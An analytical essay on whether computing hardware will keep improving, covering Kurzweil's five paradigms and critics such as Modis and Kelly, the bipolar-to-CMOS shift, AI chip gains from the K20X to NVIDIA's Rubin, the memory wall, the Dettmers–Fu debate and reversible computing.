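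Markov found one fundamental limit that is reasonably tight, from a 1988 paper by David Fisher. In t time steps, a signal can only reach processing units within a distance proportional to t. A flat chip has about t² units within that distance, and each can do about t operations in that time, so at most about t³ operations can contribute to the answer. A calculation of 10¹² operations therefore needs at least about 10⁴ time steps on a flat chip, however many units work on it. In three dimensions, the limit is about t⁴ operations, so the same calculation needs at least about 10³ time steps.

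An H100 at full speed needs a millisecond, or 1.8 million cycles, for 10¹² operations. That is about 180 times the bound for a flat chip, though the bound leaves out constant factors that could change this ratio a good deal. By the same reasoning, stacking circuits in three dimensions can at best reduce a time of t steps on a flat chip to t^(3/4), and only if the number of layers can grow without limit.

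## Have new computing technologies replaced exhausted ones before?

Computing has changed its basic technology several times, from mechanical parts and relays to vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, then integrated circuits. In the 1990s mainframes also switched to a cooler-running type of transistor. Ray Kurzweil argues from this history that another technology will take over when silicon reaches its limits. But each time, the replacement existed years before the old technology was exhausted, so these changes are weaker evidence about a future in which no replacement is ready.

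### Kurzweil's five paradigms

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed of 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. The measure is calculations per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The curve fitted to the points is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

which gives these values for the five paradigms:

| Hardware paradigm | Kurzweil's example | Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 |
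|---|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical | Calculators for the US census | 1900 | 0.00001 |
| Relay (a switch moved by a magnet) | Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking machine | 1940 | 0.06 |
| Vacuum tube | The computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election | 1952 | 2 |
| Discrete transistor | Computers for the first space launches | 1960 | 32 |
| Integrated circuit | The PC on which Kurzweil dictated the essay | 2000 | 2.5 billion |

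In Kurzweil's account, engineers look harder for an alternative as each technology's S-curve levels off, and the S-curves together form one continuous exponential. The growth also speeds up, as price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns. He expected that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain.

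The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar forecast in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He extrapolated past trends and expected cheap hardware of human capacity in the 2020s. His estimate of the brain's capacity, which he also gives in *Power and Presence*, was much lower, at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

At its 2023 price, an H100 gave about 6 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second per $1,000 in 2001 dollars, a bit more than half of Moravec's figure and about 1/350 of Kurzweil's. Price-performance had doubled about every 1.6 years since 2000, when it was 2.5 billion, whereas on Kurzweil's curve it doubles more than once a year by 2023. So growth continued but did not accelerate. Even this somewhat overstates the H100's improvement, because its 16-bit arithmetic is less precise than a PC's was in 2000.

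AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* reports that by 2009 Moravec had moved his forecast later, to 20 or 30 years away, apparently because he thought costs had been falling more slowly since 1990. AI Impacts knew of no evidence for that slowdown, and judging by the H100, his first forecast seems better.

### The model behind the curve

Kurzweil also offers a model to explain the acceleration. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing that people do, which is V times the amount they spend, N. Together these give

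dW/dt = k × N × W

where k is a constant. If spending is constant, W grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, the growth rate of W rises along with it, and the result is a double exponential, the same shape as the fitted curve. (Kurzweil's printed solution has time squared in the exponent, which is a different function, but solving the equation correctly gives the double exponential.)

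The model does not include separate computing technologies or any limit on speed. It assumes that speed always increases in proportion to knowledge, so it cannot show that a new technology will arrive when an old one is exhausted.

The model also predicts far too much acceleration. It implies that the growth rate should rise in proportion to spending, and the chip market doubled about every five years in the late twentieth century. But on Kurzweil's own fitted curve, the growth rate rose only 3.4 times in a hundred years. If the model is right about what drives progress, each extra dollar produced less progress over time.

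### From bipolar transistors to CMOS

Mainframes, the large central computers that banks and governments used, are the best-documented case of heat forcing a change of technology. Until the 1990s, the fastest mainframes used bipolar transistors, and their logic gates drew a steady current even when they weren't switching. In the CMOS circuits of today's chips, one transistor of each pair is always off, so apart from leakage they draw current only when they switch.

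According to Electronics Cooling's *Computer related thermal packaging at the millenial divide* (2000), bipolar chips of the mid-1980s gave off up to 7 watts each, or 15 to 25 watts per square centimetre, while a common CMOS microprocessor gave off 1 or 2 watts. Manufacturers packed as many as 150 bipolar chips onto one module and cooled it with water. By the early 1990s, a module could give off 2 to 5 kilowatts.

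In 1990 the three remaining makers of high-end mainframes, IBM, Fujitsu and Hitachi, all released water-cooled bipolar machines. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe CPUs to CMOS* reports that chips with 10,000 to 20,000 gates used 20 to 30 watts, or between 1 and 3 milliwatts per gate. The Pentium 4 of 2004, a CMOS chip, used several hundred times less power per gate. IBM kept its bipolar line going partly through better cooling. *The thermal management of IBM's ES/9000 advanced thermal conduction module* (Hopper, Edwards and Young, 1992) describes a module with three times the cooling capability of its predecessor.

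Mainframes remained expensive despite better cooling. *Teardown of a logic chip from a vintage IBM ES/9000 mainframe* (2021) compares a $1.5 million model from that family with a $10,000 computer built around Intel's 80486, a CMOS chip. The mainframe was about twice as fast, so the 80486 computer did about 75 times as much computing per dollar. The mainframe also had much faster access to memory and storage, so the true gap was smaller.

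For their machines due in 1995, IBM and Fujitsu moved to CMOS, which let them put a whole processor on one chip. Hitachi stayed with an improved bipolar technology that also included some CMOS. Hitachi's processors were three to four times as fast and better value at the high end, and customers bought them for the next three or four years. IBM improved its CMOS chips every year and matched bipolar speed in 1999. After 2000, Hitachi bought CMOS chips from IBM.

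To close a gap of three to four times in four years, CMOS had to gain on bipolar by 32 to 41% a year. It could do this because it was already mature. Engineers had invented CMOS in 1963, and by the 1980s it was the standard technology for portable, desktop and workstation computers. Sales of those machines paid for its development, and Dennard scaling would continue for about ten more years. IBM therefore already had a replacement for bipolar, though it had to accept slower chips for a few years.

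Bipolar technology had not reached its physical limits either. Its chips gave off 25 watts of heat per square centimetre, a quarter of what the Pentium 4 gave off in 2004, and Hitachi was still making them faster in 1995. Bipolar lost because it cost more and improved more slowly.

CMOS relieved the heat problem only briefly. CMOS processors gave off 15 to 30 watts by the early 1990s, and those in high-end workstations gave off 60 to 70 watts by the end of the decade. By 2005 engineers were again working out when they would need liquid cooling. Electronics Cooling's *High powered chip cooling air and beyond* (2005) put the limit of air cooling for one four-chip module at 60 to 84 watts per square centimetre, and found that cold plates could remove two to four times as much heat as air.

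Kurzweil's list does not include the switch from bipolar to CMOS chips, because both are integrated circuits. They are made of silicon and printed by the same basic method. Replacing silicon would be a much bigger step.

### How strong is the induction?

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues call the general form of Kurzweil's reasoning the Argument from Acceleration. According to this argument, technology has long been accelerating, and there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several decades. For hardware, the evidence is four changes between five computing paradigms.

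Four successes out of four is a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating probabilities from past outcomes, gives a chance of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%, that the next change also succeeds, and 50% that the next five all do. These figures assume that future changes resemble the earlier ones and that someone picked the four cases before knowing how they would turn out.

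Ray Kurzweil drew up his list of successive computing technologies in hindsight, so it contains only those that succeeded. IBM spent more than a decade on computers made from superconducting switches and gave up in 1983. Cray Computer Corporation built a supercomputer from gallium arsenide, a faster material than silicon, and went bankrupt in 1995. A fair count of attempts to replace a computing technology would include both.

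The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had chosen points that fit the curve. Kurzweil (2001) replied in *One Half of an Argument* that adding more machines made the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some device from 1901 had better price-performance than one from 2001. This is a good answer to the charge that the exponential is an artefact, but it doesn't show whether the next paradigm will arrive, because a long rise in the past is equally consistent with a future limit.

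Kurzweil's curve also depends more on integrated circuits than his division into five paradigms suggests. On his fit, price-performance grew by 6.5 powers of ten between 1900 and 1960, when the first four paradigms were in use, and by 7.9 between 1960 and 2000, nearly all of it from integrated circuits. Computers have now used integrated circuits for about sixty years, roughly twice as long as they used relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors combined, although Kurzweil claimed in 2001 that the time between paradigm shifts was halving every decade.

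Vacuum tubes still had room to improve when the transistor was invented, although Kurzweil writes that transistors came along when it became impossible to shrink tubes any further. Researchers were already looking for a solid-state switch in 1938, and the transistor worked in 1947, only a year after ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. ENIAC had 17,468 tubes and used 174 kilowatts to do 5,000 additions per second, or about 35 joules per addition. In 1949 a panel of experts predicted that a computer as powerful as ENIAC would one day need only 1,500 tubes and 10 kilowatts.

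That prediction also illustrates the strongest point in Kurzweil's favor. The experts extrapolated from the technology they knew and ignored the transistor, which already existed. Silicon's successor could likewise exist in a laboratory now, with most of the industry underrating it.

Because progress is measured here by price-performance, the stall in clock rates does not weaken the argument. A chip with many slow cores counts for as much as one fast core, which is reasonable for work that splits into parallel pieces. But price-performance leaves out the cost of electricity, and it can rise simply because buyers move from mainframes to mass-produced PCs.

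### The S-curve objection

Theodore Modis's objection is that every exponential in nature turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. The standard formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, a the steepness and t₀ the midpoint. Early on, this is almost the same as the exponential M × e^(a(t − t₀)). If the curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential exceeds it by p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling, the difference is 15%, which Modis takes as the point where the two become clearly different. The ceiling is then only about seven times higher.

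Modis concludes from examples including US oil production and world population that growth starts to have a serious impact on society when it reaches 7 to 13% of its ceiling. By that estimate, if computing is having a serious impact now, it can grow to at most about 14 times its current level.

Transistor counts have broken this rule. They are about 30 times higher than in the processor Modis used as his latest point in 2012, so that processor was at most 3.4% of the way to the ceiling, yet computers had already changed society greatly. The same chapter forecast that Internet use outside the US and the EU would reach a ceiling of 33% within ten years, but about two-thirds of the world's population was online by 2023. US oil output, which Modis fitted with a single S-curve, passed its 1970 peak in 2018. As Kurzweil would predict, a new technology had revived an exhausted one, because drillers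 had learned to extract oil from shale.

Early data give almost no indication of how high a growth curve's ceiling is. Modis acknowledges that the estimated ceiling for world population, based on data since the time of Christ, could be wrong by up to 75% because the curve is only 23% of the way up.

Modis's point that Kurzweil's cascade sits inside a larger S-curve is much stronger. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and then there were none left to find. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy can hold only so much computation, but expects the limit to matter only "within a couple of centuries". So both accept that there is a larger curve, but they disagree about its height. Modis expects it to be far lower, mostly because he thinks people will stop wanting more computing power, as they stopped wanting faster cars. There is no sign of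 this in 2026, when data centres could use more electricity than they can get.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the objection more cautiously in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They write that technologies follow S-curves, and that when an old one levels off, sometimes a new one replaces it and sometimes progress hits a hard limit. They add that less than a century of high technology is too little history to extrapolate far ahead.

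Kurzweil generally answers such critics by arguing that technology does not run out of resources the way rabbits run out of grass, because it draws on human ingenuity and its own earlier inventions. But clock rates stopped rising because of the 60-millivolt rule, not a lack of ingenuity.

In transport, no successor technology came. Airliners today fly about as fast as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Kurzweil concedes that transport is at the top of an S-curve, and says that communication technology has met most of the need for it. This explanation looks wrong, since the number of air passengers has roughly tripled since 2001. Kurzweil limits his law of accelerating returns to the processing and movement of information, so only the few cases in that field support his argument.

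### Kelly and Hofstadter

In his Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the writer Kevin Kelly disputes the date of the singularity more than the succession of paradigms. An exponential curve has no special point, because moving ten years along it multiplies every value by the same number. The curve therefore always seems about to shoot up, whether the observer lives in 1800 or today. Kelly also cites a chart of major historical events that Kurzweil drew with a logarithmic time axis and ended thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, it showed the singularity happening now.

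Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that the growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a point of infinite growth. But smooth growth can still have sudden effects. When the Internet's precursor grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared, while the same eightfold growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world. He rejected the extended chart because extending a line is not valid when the time axis is logarithmic.

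Kurzweil then added a condition that weakens the induction. He wrote that even on a chart with an ordinary time axis, anyone who extends the line must first check that the paradigms behind it "are available and will not saturate". So the past record is not enough to support the forecast, which also depends on showing that a specific successor works.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was harsher, describing the books of Kurzweil and Moravec in a 2007 interview as an intimate mixture of good ideas and rubbish that is very hard to separate. He has also suggested that human brains might be too weak to understand themselves, and Kelly similarly doubts that every intelligence can build a greater one. Kurzweil replies that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the compressed genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information. His argument addresses a worry about software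 and isn't evidence that faster hardware will come.

### How the forecasts turned out

People have forecast the end of chip scaling many times, usually too early and for the wrong reason. According to Modis, Gordon Moore in 1995 expected five more generations, which would have ended the trend between about 2005 and 2010. But logic density kept growing at its old pace until about 2018.

The US chip industry's 1997 roadmap was roughly right about processors' speed and total heat, but it underestimated how concentrated the heat would be, which was what mattered for cooling. Electronics Cooling reports that the roadmap forecast that processors in 2006 would run at 3.5 gigahertz and give off 160 watts from 5.2 square centimetres, or 31 watts per square centimetre. Clock rates did reach 3.5 gigahertz, but in 2004 the Pentium 4 was already giving off more than three times the forecast heat per square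 centimetre.

In January 2000, two Hewlett-Packard scientists wrote that chips would run into fundamental physical barriers some time after 2010. They calculated that switching a transistor then took about 1,000 electrons, and that on the existing trend it would take eight by 2010 and less than one by 2020. They also warned that a single factory could cost $30 billion to $50 billion by 2010. They proposed developing quantum switches, probably assembled by chemistry.

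None of what the scientists predicted happened on schedule. Voltage hit a barrier first, around 2004, well before the date they gave. Voltages stopped falling at the old rate, and gates stopped shrinking at the old rate too. The imec transistor with a 19-nanometre gate still needs about 140 electrons to switch at 0.7 volts, since each electron on its gate accounts for 5 millivolts. In 2010 TSMC began building a factory that it expected to cost about $9 billion. The scientists were right that density would run into trouble after 2010, but manufacturers dealt with it by reshaping silicon transistors, first into fins and then into sheets.

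In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. He named three-dimensional circuits as the sixth paradigm of computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected three-dimensional molecular computing to take over before 2020, most likely using carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms. The leading nanotube processor by then, built at MIT in 2019, had about 14,000 transistors, fewer than an Intel chip from 1978.

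He was partly right about building chips in three dimensions. Manufacturers now stack memory and, in Huawei's phone processor, logic, but all of these stacks are silicon. Price-performance kept improving without a sixth paradigm, largely because designers built chips specialised for the parallel arithmetic that AI uses.

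## How did AI chips keep improving after clock rates stalled?

After 2004, chip designers stopped trying to make one core much faster and used the extra transistors to build more cores. This only helps if the work can be split into pieces that run side by side. Neural networks split very well, unlike most ordinary programs, so AI chips kept improving quickly. However, some of the improvements can't be repeated, and researchers disagree about how many more are possible.

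### From one fast core to many

Intel and AMD began selling dual-core desktop processors in 2005. Under the cube law, n cores can run at n^(−1/3) of a single core's clock rate on the same total power and, in theory, do n^(2/3) times the work. For example, eight cores at half the clock rate would do four times as much.

A program written as a single sequence of steps does not benefit from additional cores because it runs on only one. If that core has a lower clock rate, the program runs slower than before.

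In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, worked out how much a partly parallel program can gain. Suppose a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among n cores. The speed-up is then

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a program takes 100 minutes on one core, and 5 of those minutes go to steps that must run in sequence, it takes 5 + 95/16 ≈ 10.9 minutes on 16 cores, which is 9 times as fast. On 256 cores it takes 5.4 minutes, or 19 times as fast. The sequential steps take 5 minutes on any number of cores, so the program can never run more than 20 times as fast.

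Slowing the cores further limits the gain from parallelism, because the sequential part of a program slows down with the clock. If the cores have to share a fixed power budget under the cube law, a program with 5% sequential work runs fastest on 38 cores at 30% of the original clock rate, and is then only 4 times as fast as on one core at the original rate. On 1,000 cores it would be 2 times as fast. Processors reduce the problem by speeding up one core while the others are idle, which is why manufacturers advertise a top clock rate for desktop chips far above the base rate.

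Neural networks avoid most of this because they consist mainly of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns gives n² results, each of them a sum of n products, and no result depends on any other. For n = 4,096 there are 69 billion products, and a large enough chip could compute them all at once. Adding up the products for each result in pairs takes 12 more rounds, so the longest chain of dependent operations has 13 steps.

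A network's layers still have to run in order, and when a model writes text, each token (a word or piece of a word) can only be computed after the one before it. Training avoids the second problem because the text already exists, so the model can predict every token of a passage at the same time. Amdahl's formula assumes a job of fixed size, but AI developers have mostly used faster chips to train bigger models, and widening a network's layers adds parallel work without adding layers.

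### Where a thousandfold gain came from

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2023, Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, explained how the company's chips had become about a thousand times faster at running neural networks in ten years. The K20X of 2012 could do 3.9 trillion operations per second, and the H100 of 2022 could do 4,000 trillion. Dally split the gain into four factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
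|---|---|
| Numbers with fewer bits | 16 |
| Specialised instructions and circuits | 12.5 |
| Finer manufacturing | 2.5 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 |

The K20X worked with 32-bit numbers and the H100 figure is for 8-bit ones. An 8-bit multiplier needs only about a sixteenth of the circuitry of a 32-bit one. Neural networks tolerate the larger rounding errors of 8-bit arithmetic because their results depend on sums of thousands of products, in which small errors mostly cancel out.

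Specialised circuits use less energy per calculation to handle instructions. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the computer scientist John Hennessy reports that a 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but a general-purpose processor uses another 20 to 40 to handle the instruction. NVIDIA's tensor core, introduced in 2017, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with one instruction. This takes 64 multiplications, so an overhead of 30 picojoules comes to less than half a picojoule for each.

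Many of a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are close to zero. If developers set half the weights to exactly zero in a regular pattern, a technique called sparsity, the H100 can skip those multiplications. This can double the chip's throughput, but only for models prepared this way.

Dally's factor of 2.5 for manufacturing understates how much Moore's law mattered. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, and NVIDIA could not have built all those specialised circuits without the extra transistors. The H100 uses three times as much power as the K20X, so although performance rose 1,000-fold, performance per watt rose only about 340-fold.

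The gain is much smaller if the number format stays the same. Rahman (2024) measured the trend across many chips in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. At that rate, speed increases about 20-fold in ten years.

### The chips of 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's two newest generations use 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number can take only about fifteen distinct values, so accuracy depends heavily on how the chip scales them. NVIDIA's format gives each block of 16 numbers its own scale factor and adds another for the whole matrix. Huang, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (June 2026) that 4-bit numbers had until recently been usable only for storage, but now support both training and inference (running a finished model) at close to 16-bit accuracy.

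| | K20X (2012) | H100 (2022) | Blackwell Ultra (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit |
| Peak operations per second (trillions) | 3.9 | 2,000 | 15,000 | 35,000–50,000 |
| Transistors (billions) | 7.1 | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| Power (watts) | 235 | 700 | 1,400 | 2,300 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 0.25 | 3.35 | 8 | 22 |
| Operations in the time it takes to fetch one number | 63 | 590 | 940 | 800–1,140 |

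The H100 figure here leaves out sparsity. NVIDIA usually quotes the higher figure for Rubin, which relies on hardware that compresses data as it passes through the chip. NVIDIA gives the lower figure for training.

Peak speed rose 18 to 25 times in the four years between the H100 and Rubin, continuing the previous decade's pace of about a doubling every year. But the newer gains depend more on added silicon and power. Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100, on twice as much silicon. It also uses 3.3 times as much power, and the previous increase of that size took ten years.

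Much of the remaining gain comes from using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. If a 4-bit operation counts as half an 8-bit operation, Rubin does 2.7 to 3.8 times as much arithmetic per watt as the H100, or 28 to 40% more each year.

Links between chips have improved too. NVIDIA sold the H100 in groups of eight, and now joins 72 chips in a rack with connections fast enough for them to work almost as one. Fast links matter most for models made of many "experts", sub-networks of which only a few handle each token. The experts can be spread over a rack's chips if the chips can pass tokens around quickly. In NVIDIA's measurements on such a model, a rack of Blackwell Ultra chips supported up to 20 times as many simultaneous AI agents per megawatt as the H200, a version of the H100 with better memory.

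### Performance per dollar and per watt

According to *Trends in AI* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval for the annual growth rate is 36% to 66%.

Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar from the chips that companies bought each quarter, through the end of 2025. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still ordering the H100 and H200, and then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell took over. The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise the result. The trend looks similar over a longer period. The Blackwell Ultra is about 37 times as cost-effective as NVIDIA's P100 of 2016, a doubling about every 1.7 years.

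A chip's price depends on profit margins as well as engineering. In Epoch AI's table, Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra. But Google designs the TPU, so Epoch AI counts only what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's price includes its profit. If competition cut into that profit, performance per dollar would rise without any change in the chips.

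Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubled about every two years. Meta's MTIA chip was the most efficient at the time, performing up to 1.5 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100. An earlier Epoch AI study, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, found that efficiency doubled only every three years across 47 chips from 2010 to 2023. The difference probably comes from which chips each study counted. Even at the faster rate, efficiency grows more slowly than demand for computing, so data centres use more power every year.

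### The memory wall

An arithmetic circuit does no work while it waits for data. Since 2012, arithmetic speed on NVIDIA's chips has risen about 10,000-fold, while the rate at which they can read from memory has risen about 90-fold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall.

The memory bottleneck exists because memory is some distance from the arithmetic circuits. Smaller transistors make arithmetic faster and more energy-efficient, but they do little to reduce the energy and time needed to move a bit along a wire from another chip. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip already takes hundreds of times as much energy as an operation on it.

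Based on the figures in SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, an H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory, so it stays busy only if it does about 590 operations for every number it fetches. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2,700 operations for every number that goes in or out, so memory doesn't slow the chip down in this case.

When a chip generates text for one user, it has to read through the model's weights for each new token, and it uses each weight for just one multiplication and one addition. An H100 could do 590 operations in the time it takes to read one weight, so it is busy only about 0.3% of the time. Serving hundreds of users at once keeps it busier, because the chip uses each weight for all of them before fetching the next. But operators can serve only so many users at once, because each conversation needs its own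 memory and users don't want to wait.

NVIDIA's H200 shows how much memory matters. It has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, which is also 1.4 times as fast. It runs a 70-billion-weight model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100 does, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay from the venture capital firm Wing. The gain is larger than 1.4 times, probably because the extra memory also lets the chip serve more users at once.

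SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared two versions of Blackwell. On paper, the newer version should have done 1.25 times as much work per dollar, but it did up to 2.31 times as much because its larger memory allowed ways of dividing up the model that did not fit on the older one.

Counting only arithmetic can therefore mislead in either direction. Epoch AI now also uses an index that includes memory and the links between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. By this measure, the Blackwell Ultra is 8 times as good as the H200, according to a Russian news summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). In arithmetic adjusted for bits, it is less than 4 times as good. When Epoch AI checked the index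 against a real system, however, the Blackwell Ultra reached only about half of the predicted speed.

Memory speed has recently kept closer pace with arithmetic speed than it used to. The number of operations a chip can do for each number it fetches from memory rose ninefold between 2012 and 2022 but less than twofold in the four years since. Nvidia's Rubin chip has memory 2.75 times as fast as its predecessor's and does arithmetic 2.3 to 3.3 times as fast.

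### Dettmers and Fu

In December 2025, two researchers who both work on making AI run efficiently drew opposite conclusions from these facts. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods for running models on low-precision numbers. His *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) argues that "GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do everything people can.) In his view, performance per cost peaked around 2018, and since then chipmakers have only added features that each give a one-time gain. He lists 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that speeds up copying data, then 8-bit and finally 4-bit numbers.

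His own research found which low-precision formats work best, and chipmakers have adopted them. He argues that going further would only trade arithmetic speed against memory use. Better ways of linking chips in racks might still help, but he expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers argued that this also limits AI. Each equal gain in a model's ability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. As long as chips improved exponentially, developers could pay for this with roughly steady growth in spending. Without better chips, spending has to grow exponentially, and he thought this left "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

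A week later Dan Fu replied with an essay titled *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu is a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that the constraints are real but argues that AI is nowhere near them. Leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and inference often uses less than 10%. Fu thinks better software and 4-bit training could recover much of the rest. He adds that today's models were trained on older hardware, so they don't yet reflect the newest and largest clusters.

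The two arguments are more compatible than their titles suggest, because low utilisation is partly a result of the memory wall, Dettmers's main subject. The H100 that serves one user runs at 0.3% of its peak because it is waiting for memory, not because its software is bad. So software can recover only some of the unused capacity, and nobody has shown how much. Even raising training utilisation from 20% to 100% would be another one-time gain, a factor of five, equal to about four years of progress at 49% a year.

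Dettmers's argument about number formats is well supported. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is down to one bit. Accuracy would probably suffer well before that.

### The year since

Dettmers's claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018 was already wrong when he made it. According to Epoch AI, the Blackwell Ultra offers 3.7 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020. That is an improvement of about 30% a year, which is slower than the recent trend.

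Rubin is a fairer test of his forecast because it uses the same 4-bit numbers as the chip before it, so it can't benefit from a new format. Its peak speed per watt is 1.4 to 2 times that of the earlier chip. On Epoch AI's index, Rubin serves about 2.2 times as many requests per chip, or 1.3 times as many per watt.

NVIDIA (2026) reports far larger gains, of 5 to 10 times the output per kilowatt on three models. Its headline comparison, at more than 10 times, required at least 50 tokens per second for each user. At that speed, 32 Rubin chips handled 1,024 requests at once, while 48 Blackwell Ultra chips handled only 48, or one per chip. Under those conditions the older chips benefit little from sharing weights between users, so the comparison measures them near their worst performance. The gap should be smaller at lower speeds. For most work, the gain is probably between Epoch AI's factor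 and NVIDIA's.

GPUs did improve meaningfully in 2026, even by the least generous of these measures. But much of Rubin's gain comes from faster memory, better packaging and rack-level design, which Dettmers had named as the improvements still to come. It is not yet clear whether these will run out in 2027, as he forecast. Epoch AI expects the move to Rubin to bring a smaller gain than the previous step, a factor of 2.2 on its index compared with 8 from the H200 to the Blackwell Ultra.

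His forecast about scaling covers another year, and so far there is no sign of the plateau he suspected. Epoch AI's index of model ability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering, so part of this faster progress came from a new way of using computing power, not only from bigger chips or longer training runs.

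*AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) offers some support for Dettmers. Lockwood, who spent a year supporting the training of a very large model, describes how OpenAI and Microsoft built a huge supercomputer for the successor to GPT-4. The resulting model was disappointing, and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2025. That is one model, and developers have since found better uses for their largest machines. But it suggests that Dettmers was right to doubt scaling by size alone, even though the slowdown he expected did not happen.

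## What could replace silicon logic?

AI chips have improved since 2004 through more transistors, numbers with fewer bits and faster memory, but nearly all of them still charge a wire and then discharge it, losing the stored energy. Several other kinds of hardware would avoid that loss or another of silicon's limits.

A fair test counts the energy of the whole system, including memory and any conversion between analog and digital signals. Developers often publish figures for the arithmetic circuits alone. At full speed, NVIDIA's Rubin does 8 to 11 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, counting two 4-bit operations as one 8-bit operation. Its power rating includes the memory beside the processor. The H100 does 2.9 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, or 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations.

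### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing is the only candidate aimed at the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. It avoids the limit by not erasing bits. The Toffoli gate, which Tommaso Toffoli devised around 1980, can compute the AND of two bits without losing information. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips if both of them are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and a second pass through the gate returns it to 0.

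Suppose a circuit has to work out whether a, b and c are all 1:

1. Apply the gate to a, b and a blank bit s, which then holds a AND b.
2. Apply it to s, c and a blank bit r, which then holds the answer.
3. Apply it to a, b and s again, which returns s to 0.

The circuit can now reuse s without having erased it, at the price of three gates instead of two.

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1973 that the trick works for whole programs. Landauer had considered having a computer record every step, but dropped the idea because the records would fill its memory, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025). *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes Bennett's method in three stages. The computer runs the program forward while recording each step, copies the answer into blank memory, and runs the program backward. The backward run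 clears the record step by step. It also turns the original answer back into the input, so the copy has to come first. Copying into blank memory loses no information, because subtracting the original from the copy makes the memory blank again.

A reversible computation can finish with only its input and answer left in memory. Bennett (2011) writes in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that any deterministic computation can run this way if it keeps a copy of its input. Neural networks suit this method well because most of a model's input is its weights, which stay in memory anyway.

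### The price in time and memory

Running a program forward and then backward doubles the number of steps, and the record grows with the length of the run. In 1989 Bennett showed how to shrink the record by saving only some intermediate states and recomputing the rest. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* (Vitányi, 2005) gives the general result that a computation taking T steps and S units of memory can run reversibly in a number of steps proportional to T, with memory proportional to S × T^ε, for any ε above zero. A smaller ε requires a larger multiple of T steps.

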